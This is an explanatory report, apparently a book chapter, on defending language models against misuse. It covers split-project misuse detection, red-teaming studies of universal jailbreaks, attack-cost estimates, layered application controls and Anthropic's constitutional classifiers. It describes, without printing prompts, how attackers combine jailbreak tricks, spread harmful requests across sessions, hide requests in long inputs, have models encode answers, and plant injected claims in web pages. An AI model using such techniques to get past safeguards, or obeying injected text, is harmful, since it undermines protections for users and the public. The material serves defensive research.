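Defenders of model-level safety can argue that the text of a request often contains many clues about the user's purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models use such clues. It used 115 tasks, each written in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions, and another model graded the answers. When unsafe answers counted as zero, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.56 out of 1 for helpfulness, and the average was 0.42. A perfect score is impossible because there is often little safe help to give on a malicious request. But models with similar average safety differed in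 how often they stayed safe on all three versions of a task, and small changes in wording could change how they handled the ambiguous version.

Better training could fix much of that, since the clues were in the prompt. For example, high-level answers to the ambiguous requests were often unsafe, while answers that first turned the request into a safer task rarely were. Inferring intent from such clues should catch people who reveal what they want, but it does much less against someone who has learned which wording sounds benign.

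### A harmful project in innocent pieces

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes a fraud in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at every step, from cover letters to interview answers. Any job seeker might make the same requests. The paper uses the case to argue that a defender has to look at a user's whole history. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) had already concluded that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse without producing a malicious output.

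*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how splitting up a harmful project affects whether models help with it. Nine models were given the parts of two projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon. The average success rate was 18.7% when the parts came in one prompt, 26% when they were spread over one conversation and 37.4% when they were in separate sessions. A run counted as a success if it met half of a checklist, a threshold the paper calls a convention, so many of the successful runs probably produced nothing usable. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful rise.

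The missing information here is the user's history, which the provider's account records can hold. Isak and Dressman's detector has a model read the assistant's answers in each session and mark which items they contain from a list of attack components that experts wrote in advance. If vⱼ is the row of ones and zeros for session j, the user's record after k sessions is

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₖ

Once any session produces a component, it stays in V. Repeated components and harmless chats add nothing. The detector flags the user when V contains a fixed fraction of the components of any one attack. On a test set of 336 scenarios, it caught 75.0% of the attacks, while a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6%. Their flags were correct about equally often.

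A user's history improves misuse detection more when the detector is a stronger model. Brown and colleagues scored detectors by how often they ranked a harmful case above a harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. When the detectors judged a user's most suspicious past prompts instead of single prompts, a fine-tuned Llama Guard with 8 billion parameters improved from 76% to 79%, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 improved from 71% to 86%. Attackers could still cause more false alarms by mixing in many harmless queries.

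A developer can also pass some of the history to the model. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries," which carry relevant context from earlier ChatGPT conversations into later ones on sensitive subjects such as self-harm. The model can then know some of what happened in other conversations, but only because OpenAI stores the summaries and decides how long to use them.

Both detectors assume that the provider can link all of a user's sessions, which fails if the user has several accounts. Isak and Dressman leave this problem to future work, but suggest linking accounts through payment details or device identifiers, since it is harder to have many of those. If someone spreads the work across several providers, none of them has the full history. Narayanan and Kapoor are still probably right that judging an account is easier than judging a query. A reviewer may have hundreds of messages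 as evidence and more than a few seconds to decide, and can sometimes compare the messages with an attack that has already happened.

### Rules that belong to the product

A model's default rules have to suit many products at once. Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, argue in a position paper that products should differ, and sometimes contradict each other, because their users, local laws and business aims differ. They cite a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which ignored the setting where people would use the model.

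They want red teams to start from a product's written safety rules, so everyone knows beforehand what counts as a breach, and to test everything connected to the product, including its tools and data sources. For the pharmacy assistant, that would mean logging in as a customer and trying to get a neighbor's refill list through the real chat window. A test of the bare model could not find that flaw, because it has no refill records.

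Wang and colleagues discuss the objection that a company with lax rules will pass if researchers judge each product only by its own rules. They accept that research on risks to society needs a common standard of harm, but warn that people disagree about what it should contain.

The model-level reply is strongest here because the missing information is a page of rules that the pharmacy can write into the system prompt. Models have become much better at following such rules, as o1's results in the tutoring test showed. Some rules also require judgment that a simple software check can't supply, and for those a company can add a classifier that reads its policy. Fortune (2025) reported on a set of these classifiers from OpenAI, which let a company change its rules by editing a document. Some safety experts warned that the classifiers could give a false sense of security because OpenAI had made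 their weights public.

Instructions don't work well for rules that depend on facts about the user. For example, applying a pharmacy's rule "Show customers only their own prescriptions" requires knowing who is logged in. The pharmacy's software can get that information from the login system and return only that customer's file, whatever query the model sends. A customer who jailbreaks the assistant then can't get a neighbor's prescriptions, because the assistant never receives them.

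### When a tool acts on the answer

Tools can make a harmless output harmful. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent can safely create and save a sensitive image, and can safely use an email tool for most purposes, but emailing that image to certain people would do harm. Clicking to save a password in a browser is sensible on a personal computer but dangerous on a public one.

These cases depend on facts outside the conversation, such as who will receive the email or who else uses the computer. The software that runs the tools can hold a list of approved recipients, or ask a person to confirm before anything leaves the company.

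An agent can look up some of these facts or ask the user, so they are easier to learn than a stranger's intentions. But it learns them by reading, and in an indirect prompt injection the attacker has written part of what it reads. An attacker can write on a webpage that an address belongs to an approved recipient, but can't edit a list that only the company's administrators control. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, found that monitors judging an agent's actions detected injected instructions far better than monitors judging the content of the conversation, though all of them were poor at locating the point where a project split into parts became harmful.

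### What trained refusals still do

The AI policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe responded to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. His position is closer to theirs than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also make exceptions.

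O'Keefe's position is easiest to defend for open-weight models that people run privately, where the developer's outside controls don't reach. The trained refusals come with the weights and work until the user removes them. The model still lacks context about how it is being used, and nobody is there to supply it. A company that hosts the same model for other people could supply that context, and Narayanan and Kapoor propose standards for monitoring and reporting misuse that would apply to anyone who hosts a model, open or closed.

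A filter may also understand a request less well than the model it protects, particularly if it is smaller or reads less of the conversation. In results from Saebo and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8's provider filter, which accounted for all of that model's refusals, blocked 93.0% of the lower-risk demonstrations but only 75.8% of the higher-risk ones. It is unclear whether the model would have done better, because the filter stopped it before it could finish. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt any control that has to interpret the same text as the model, though not a login check or a list of approved recipients, which don't have to understand the request.

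## What does red teaming find that training missed?

A developer can train a model only against the attacks it knows about. Red teaming looks for other attacks, and often finds ones that work on models that do well on ordinary tests. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, asked flagship models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and SpaceXAI for help with weapons and cyberattacks. When the testers asked directly about chemical weapons or explosives, every model refused almost every request. When they added combinations of tricks, drawn mostly from public sources, two of the four models gave detailed help, and hundreds of the combinations each worked on most of the requests in at least one field.

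### Setting the rules and choosing access

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a red-teaming exercise from start to finish. FAR.AI first defined failure as specific, usable help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive or cyber attack. The attacker in its threat model can send requests to the models like any paying developer, knows the tricks that circulate online, and wants one method that works repeatedly.

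OpenAI also concentrates on reusable attacks because, according to its GPT-5.6 system card, serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would need rapidly increasing effort and get worse results. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer that gets past its safeguards than about repeated troubleshooting tailored to a user's project.

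FAR.AI's testers used a language model to draft 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of the five fields. Half state a harmful purpose in general terms, and the other half are technical questions that mention no purpose. Two outside experts checked whether each technical question made scientific sense and whether an honest professional might ask it. This review avoids much of the problem of missing context. The experts agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous and legitimate work overlap more.

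The tester's access determines what a test can show. FAR.AI used the companies' public programming interfaces, so its requests met whatever filters each company was running as well as the model's trained refusals. A successful attack got past all of these defenses, but when an attack fails, an outsider can't tell which defense stopped it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the model without its production safeguards, which isolates what training achieved. Outsiders usually need the developer's help to run that kind of test. In 2025, for example, OpenAI built special configurations for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models.

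### Searching for failures

FAR.AI's team collected 67 building blocks for attacks, such as ways to frame a request, disguise its text or surround it with other material. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, too many to run, so the team took two samples. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500 from the building blocks that tend to work.

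Trying even 1,500 combinations on every request and every model would have taken many runs, so the team screened them. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a field, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team ran those that passed on all 72 requests in the field and called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of them (75%).

The first screen uses few resources and rejects few combinations that work well. If all requests were equally hard, a combination that worked three times in four would pass it about 97% of the time, compared with about 6% for one that worked one time in five.

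The team left out methods that adapt an attack to the target model's responses, because running them for every request would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues say these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The exercise therefore measures resistance only to known tricks and their combinations, and a determined attacker would try more than that.

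### Grading the answers

Several hundred thousand prompts produce too many answers for people to read, so FAR.AI had GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, score each answer on three measures: how fully it complied, how well it addressed the request, and how much of a checklist of harmful details it covered. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 0.75 out of 1 on each of the first two measures and 0.5 on the checklist. This excludes answers that sound cooperative but contain little harmful detail, while still counting those that open with an apology and then give dangerous help.

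Five members of FAR.AI's red team then labeled 600 answers by hand. After they rechecked the disagreements, the automated graders matched the human labels 89.0% of the time. The graders wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless answers, but they missed 23.6% of the successful attacks.

That is a high miss rate for a test with a 75% threshold. If the graders missed 23.6% of the successes of a combination that works on 90% of requests, its measured rate would be about 69%, and it wouldn't count as universal. The misses probably cluster among vaguer answers, so the effect on the strongest attacks may be smaller. Still, the study's counts are more likely to be too low than too high, especially in biology, where the graders missed a third of the successes.

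Nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The human labelers were experts in red teaming, not weapons, and judged whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess. An answer could meet that standard but still contain a mistake that would ruin the attacker's project. Timm and colleagues advise against relying on such mistakes for safety, citing recent research in which more capable models kept their abilities when jailbroken.

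### What FAR.AI found

The table gives the results for the four current models. The last column is FAR.AI's spending on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
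| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The expert's sample was half the size, so the counts understate how much the expert helped. The share of combinations that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert hadn't tuned the combinations to any particular model or field, and they were more likely than the random ones to work in three or more fields.

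The expert and the random search found much the same weak spots. Across the ten pairs of field and vulnerable model, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already found. That is fair for this exercise, but the expert had to build attacks from the same 67 parts and spread the attempts evenly over the main types of attack. Someone free to invent a new type might have found different weaknesses.

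Newer versions were not always safer. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came before the two models that resisted the attacks, had none in either search.

Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. That is plausible, since both companies had such layers in production by mid-2025, but this test can't confirm it because FAR.AI did not test the same models without their filters. Better refusal training could account for some or even most of the difference.

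### Ranking what turns up

A red team usually finds more problems than the developer can fix at once, and some matter far more than others. For the pharmacy assistant, a reliable way to see a neighbor's prescription refills would be worse than any number of rude jokes.

FAR.AI ranked its findings by how many requests an attack got the model to answer, in how many fields, and how few resources the team needed to find it. These are good measures of how exposed a model is, but they don't show how much closer an answer would bring someone to a working weapon, which takes specialists to judge. The industry had no agreed scale for this as of September 2026, when OpenAI said it was working with other companies to define a common rating system for jailbreaks.

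### What $58 measures

The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 is an average, which implies that FAR.AI spent roughly $3,700 on model usage in the random search to find 63 universal jailbreaks. The same average for cyberattacks alone is $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the study. Neither number includes the cost of building the toolkit or paying the people who ran it. FAR.AI describes them as measures of how hard an attack is to find, not as prices anyone would pay.

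An attacker needs only one good jailbreak but has to be sure that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore modeled someone who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first one that proves itself:

expected cost ≈ price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried

The attacker tests each combination on eight requests and continues to 103 only if at least half succeed. With 103 requests, the attacker can tell with reasonable confidence whether a combination works 85% of the time or only 75%. If one combination in ten passes the screen, the attacker sends an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5, requests per combination. The estimated number of requests also rises when the successes closely resemble one another, because ten versions of one trick are a single weakness.

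Under these assumptions, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. An attacker who skipped the screen would pay several times as much, up to about $950 for Grok and $6,200 for Gemini. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is "more than $14,200" in every field. That figure is a statistical lower bound for an attacker using this method, and it doesn't show that a jailbreak exists.

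The dollar amounts depend heavily on such choices, but the models ranked in the same order under every setting FAR.AI tried, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

### Experts, crowds and programs

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid crowd workers to attack chat models and published 38,961 of the attempts in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while models without that training did not. In the same year, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one model write test questions for another and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. They found tens of thousands of such replies.

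Automated programs are the most efficient way to try many attacks, and a developer can rerun the same attacks on every release. But a program with a fixed set of parts will only find combinations of those parts. Skilled people can invent new attacks and recognize when an answer would actually help an attacker, though a few people have limited time and another team may not be able to reproduce their work.

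Crowds bring more variety to red teaming. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that runs red-teaming contests, lists 19 contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes. In one set of contest figures, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and got them to break their rules 157,308 times. Only 1,179 of those people, about a quarter, succeeded at least once.

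Large totals can also be misleading. AISI reports that a contest it ran with Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. If many of them are variations on a few tricks, a developer might have only a few things to fix.

Expert teams also automate their attacks. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's red team, after a system refused a request, used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave detailed instructions. The program made the repeated attempts, but people had built it and could judge whether the result mattered.

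### How long experts need

AISI measures a model's defenses by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported finding one for every system it had tested. The answers it got were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, which addresses some of the doubt about the quality of jailbroken answers.

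In at least one comparison, the expert time needed to get past a model's safeguards rose sharply. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. The older one took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack still worked. The newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the team had to develop a new attack. But the comparison covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended fields, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

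Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gave more of these timings in a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. People online can post a shocking answer on the day a model comes out while the developer's own report says its safeguards are strong, partly because the two may be testing different subjects.

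Davies also argued that the improvement came from companies' investment in defenses, not from smarter models. AISI used data from a contest with Gray Swan to compare models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attack. The scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies acknowledged that the test is a crude measure of capability, but the result suggests that developers can't simply wait for models to become capable enough to recognize attacks.

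OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) lists targeted red teaming for advanced cybersecurity and biology among the company's pre-release checks. AISI's testers then took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many steps.

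FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 in the week of June 29 and found no universal jailbreak among the 1,500 combinations it tried. OpenAI had updated its safeguards after AISI's work, and the two teams used different requests, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, the results are what one would expect if fixed attacks miss weaknesses that people can find by adapting. A developer that ran only the automated test might reasonably conclude that no more testing was needed.

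Testing of the next release, GPT-5.6, seems to have had similar results. The security vendor Penligent writes that, according to OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. FAR.AI's later sweep of GPT-5.6 Sol, again with fixed attacks, found no jailbreaks. As of late October 2026, AISI had not announced a newer timing on its blog.

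Hours of expert time are hard to turn into an estimate of risk. AISI's team has years of practice and its own software, so a novice would probably take far longer. AISI expects this but hasn't measured it. AISI also often works with the developer's cooperation, while a real attacker might lose their account partway through. But once one person publishes a jailbreak, everyone else can use it in minutes, as AISI did with the older of the two systems it tested.

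Published attacks can also keep working on newer models. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Trying again

Gray Swan's tracker covers more recent models than either study and reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the rate for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. In a public contest that month, the rate across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

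Gray Swan's summary does not specify whether the rates for chemical and biological weapons are for the model alone or for the service with its filters on, so the rates shouldn't be treated as a measure of safety training or compared directly with OpenAI's tests of the model alone.

A rate of 1.4% sounds low, but attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

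1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker's chance of at least one success reaches one half after n = log(0.5) / log(1 − p) attempts. That is about 12 attempts for p = 5.7% and about 50 for p = 1.4%. Someone could make 50 attempts in an afternoon, so the 38 extra attempts the better model requires help the defender mainly if somebody is watching the account.

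Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. It overestimates when some requests are much harder to unlock than others. In an extreme case, 14 of every 1,000 requests always succeed and the others never do. The average rate is 1.4%, but an attacker who keeps retrying one randomly chosen request still has only a 1.4% chance of success after 50 attempts. For a given average rate, the more the rate varies between requests, the less repetition helps. A provider that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests also reduces n, the number of attempts.

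The formula underestimates the attacker's chance of success when the attacker learns from each reply. Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and with attacks that developed over a conversation. Single-message attacks succeeded at similar rates against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%), but over a conversation the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. A test with only single messages would have missed most of the difference between the two models. Under the formula, reaching the higher rates would take about five independent tries on Claude and ten on GPT-5.4. Three Amazon models resisted attacks over a conversation better than single-message attacks.

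The contest figures on Gray Swan's tracker also show that some attackers succeed much more often than others. The average success rate was 2.8% per message. If every message had that chance, half of the people who sent 25 messages would have succeeded at least once, and the average entrant sent more than 1,200. Yet about three-quarters of entrants never succeeded. Many probably gave up after a few messages, but differences in skill must also be part of the reason.

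Measuring repeated attacks is better than extrapolating from one. In OpenAI's conversation tests of GPT-6 Astra, an attacker program adapts to the model's replies, and the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it never gives unsafe help. Gray Swan similarly used 1,810 attacks from its contests to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 indirect prompt injection attempts would succeed in a given scenario. The estimate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for a version of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on.

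### From a finding to a repair

Between May and August 2025, AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between attacks. The two teams met about once a week. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes in the product, and others led OpenAI to enforce its usage policy.

OpenAI used red-teaming findings to improve both external controls and training for its next models. For GPT-5.6, it used universal jailbreaks from automated red teaming to extend what its safeguards outside the model could catch. For GPT-6 Astra, it focused more on the model itself, using adversarial training with an automated attacker called GPT-Red.

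On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so Sol failed to refuse almost five times as many. Some of that gap may come from how OpenAI builds such tests. In the fixed tests described in its system card, attacker models wrote the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so an earlier model was bound to score badly. Sol and Astra also differ in much more than their robustness training.

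A developer could easily improve a model's test scores by training it on the same attacks used in the tests. To guard against this, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each fixed test from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra also did better than earlier models in the conversation tests, where the attackers were new to it as well. This is reasonable evidence that the training helps against attacks the model hasn't seen, at least those from automated attackers of a broadly similar kind.

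A patch can stop the exact attack reported but miss a similar one. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each finding into a template, so that later tests include variations on it and combinations with other tricks. The retest also has to use the version that customers will get. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, OpenAI made several updates, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

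## How do application-level controls work?

Many of the fixes that follow red teaming are made in the software around the model. This software runs a series of separate checks, in a fairly standard order, as it handles a customer's request. Each check uses different evidence, so each misses different problems.

### One request through a guarded product

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's chat assistant to move a refill to another branch and, in the same message, asks how many of the tablets would be dangerous to take with sleeping pills. The assistant would have to change a medical record and give a fact that could prevent an overdose or help someone plan one.

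The pharmacy's software first checks the customer's password, and perhaps a code sent to their phone, to determine whose records the session can open. The model's developer separately checks the pharmacy and decides which models and safeguards its account gets. Neither check catches someone using a stolen password, or a real customer who decides to do something dishonest. The developer may also see only the pharmacy's account, not which of its thousands of customers is using it.

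An input classifier then scores how likely the message is to break a written policy, and the software blocks the message if the score is above a threshold. A classifier for weapons would give the question about tablets a low score, while a crude one for self-harm might score it high enough to be blocked. Input screening is weakest when the wording hides the subject or when the danger appears only in the answer.

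If the message gets through, the software puts the pharmacy's system prompt in front of it. The prompt might include instructions to warn about drug interactions, offer a crisis line to anyone who seems distressed, and refer questions about children to a pharmacist. These instructions give the model context but can't guarantee its behavior, because its training determines how closely it follows them. They also can't cover cases their author didn't anticipate.

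The model's trained refusals apply when it writes the answer. By then it has the system prompt, the conversation and any records the software has fetched, which is often more than the filters have. It might warn against the combination, leave out the number and ask whether the customer is safe. It can still miss a harmful request if the disguise is unfamiliar or the text doesn't reveal the purpose.

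While the model generates an answer, a probe can measure its activations and an output classifier can check the text. The software then lets the answer continue, stops it, or sends it to a slower but better check. Customers see the text as the model generates it, so if the software stops a harmful answer late, part of it is already on the screen. This screening also misses an answer that is harmless by itself but completes a harmful project begun in other sessions.

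To move a customer's refill to another branch, the model uses a tool. It produces a structured request that names the tool, the customer and the branch, and ordinary software decides whether to carry it out. The software can check that the customer number matches the login, that the request changes only what the assistant is allowed to change (the branch but not the dose), and that the customer has pressed a button to confirm. The software has no information about why the model made the request, so it will carry out a permitted action even if it serves a bad purpose.

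The log keeps the message, the scores, the answer and the tool request. Logging doesn't block anything at the time, but a program or a reviewer can later search the log for patterns across many messages if the pharmacy saved the right details, kept them long enough and pays someone to review them.

Finally, the pharmacy or the developer can warn, restrict or close an account. This works partly because most attacks fail, and the failures leave a record. Take an attacker whose attempts each succeed 1.4% of the time. Suppose the provider notices one failed attempt in five and closes the account at the third. The attacker's chance of succeeding before then is

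1 − (0.197 / (0.197 + 0.014))³ ≈ 19%

where 0.197 is the chance that an attempt fails and the provider notices. With three accounts the chance goes back up to 46%, so enforcement depends heavily on how hard it is to open another account. It also depends on the provider being right, because a mistaken closure costs an honest customer far more than a single refused question does.

### From a written policy to training data

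The input and output classifiers have the hardest task in this sequence because they have to interpret text that someone may have written to mislead them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built a pair. The threat model is a person without scientific training who wants help with a long and dangerous process. That person can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so they need a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets detailed answers to most of their questions. Anthropic therefore designed the classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks and accepts that some individual answers will leak.

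Developers start by writing a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the restricted categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The permitted categories include listing common medications and explaining household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found the permitted categories essential for limiting refusals. A classifier trained only on examples of dangerous chemistry could easily learn to block harmless chemistry too.

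Anthropic then generated many labeled examples with a "helpful-only" model, which it had trained to be useful but not to refuse. This model wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any accidental refusals. Programs multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt and applying known jailbreak styles, alone and in combination. An automated red-teaming program wrote further attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several messages. To reduce false alarms, Anthropic added harmless conversations collected from contractors.

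If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the policy, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the model they protect. As with safety fine-tuning, though, a request unlike any of the examples may get through.

### Stopping an answer partway

The input classifier is a language model that predicts a label for the entire input. Anthropic trained it to block forbidden requests and attempts to set up a code between the user and the model, since the output classifier might not detect forbidden content in a coded answer.

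The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing. It is a language model with an extra layer that estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. When the probability passes a threshold, the software stops the answer.

To train it, Anthropic takes an answer with tokens t₁ to t_T and a label y, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

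λ × L_next + the sum, for k from 1 to T, of L_label(y, p(y = 1 | t₁ … t_k))

L_label is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability after k tokens. L_next is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly. It keeps the network from losing its general language ability, and λ sets its weight.

The software can't undo a decision to stop an answer, so that decision depends on the highest score the answer has reached so far. Training on that maximum from the beginning tends to be unstable, because the classifier then learns from only one token in each answer. Anthropic began by training on the score at each token and gradually shifted to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

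### What people and programs got past it

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that organizes rewards for finding security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described how the defenses worked, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got all ten answered. Most participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

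Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate using the participants' own reports and acknowledge that it may be too high. An answer counted as a success if it had at least half as many of the expected details as a typical answer from the helpful-only model.

None of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. Under a stricter standard that required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report had answers to more than five, and nobody had answers to more than six across all their reports. The questions differed greatly in difficulty, and only four reports had an answer to the hardest, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

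One report seemed at first to have answered everything because a bug in the surrounding software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had worked, but the customer would still have received part of the harmful answer.

The main limitation of this result is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. A filter that refused everything would have resisted attacks even better. The exercise showed that a very strict pair of classifiers could withstand a lot of skilled effort, which nobody could have assumed beforehand, but the prototype refused too many requests for any company to sell it.

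Sharma and colleagues also argue that the most successful participants mainly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions to sound innocent or by getting very long answers that happened to include many of the expected details. This is convincing for the long answers but less so for the rewording, because a careful attacker would also use innocent-sounding questions to get technical content past a filter.

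The researchers replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against versions of the system with and without each safeguard. The helpful-only model gave forbidden help on about 16% of these prompts, and the model with ordinary safety training on about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. This is strong evidence that the classifiers stopped attacks that trained refusals did not, but it is a poor measure of the refusals, since the participants had written these prompts to get past them. Even the helpful-only model's rate was low, probably because many prompts had changed the question so much that an unrestricted model no longer gave the expected details.

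A separate automated test used more practical classifiers, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, to protect a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. The 5,681 jailbreak attempts used techniques that Anthropic had left out of the classifiers' training. They succeeded 86% of the time against the model with only its safety training, and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers on.

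| Measurement | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Success on replayed human prompts (strict prototype) | about 14% | 0.5% |
| Success on held-out automated attempts (practical version) | 86% | under 5% |

Anthropic had removed every attack that failed against the helpful-only model, so the 86% is the share of the remaining attacks that safety training failed to stop. The figure would be lower for an ordinary mix of attacks. Anthropic had also used jailbreak data from this work to choose the thresholds, which may have made the classifiers look slightly better than they are.

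The practical version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. The rise was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed for an answer. Both figures were lower than for general-purpose models that the researchers had instructed, rather than trained, to act as filters. Larger classifiers and more training data also improved robustness, so a developer willing to spend more can get more protection.

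A filter that lets some answers through could still stop someone who needs many correct steps in a row. If a person gets a detailed answer to each question 60% of the time, the chance of getting ten out of ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model that allows for partial answers to suggest that the safeguards could reduce the help available for long projects by orders of magnitude. They call the model illustrative. It assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and an attacker who can retry failed questions will do better.

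Human attackers had tested only the strict prototype, since the practical version had faced only automated attacks. It was still unknown whether one system could withstand human attackers without disrupting ordinary users.

### Why the successor reads the whole exchange

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that people could get past a usable version of the paired classifiers. Some attackers scattered a request through a long, mostly harmless input, so the input classifier did not recognize it. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier never saw.

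Such disguises can also make the model's answers less accurate. On a hard science test, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly, but only 49% under one of these attacks and 32.3% under another. This loss of accuracy helps defenders somewhat, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

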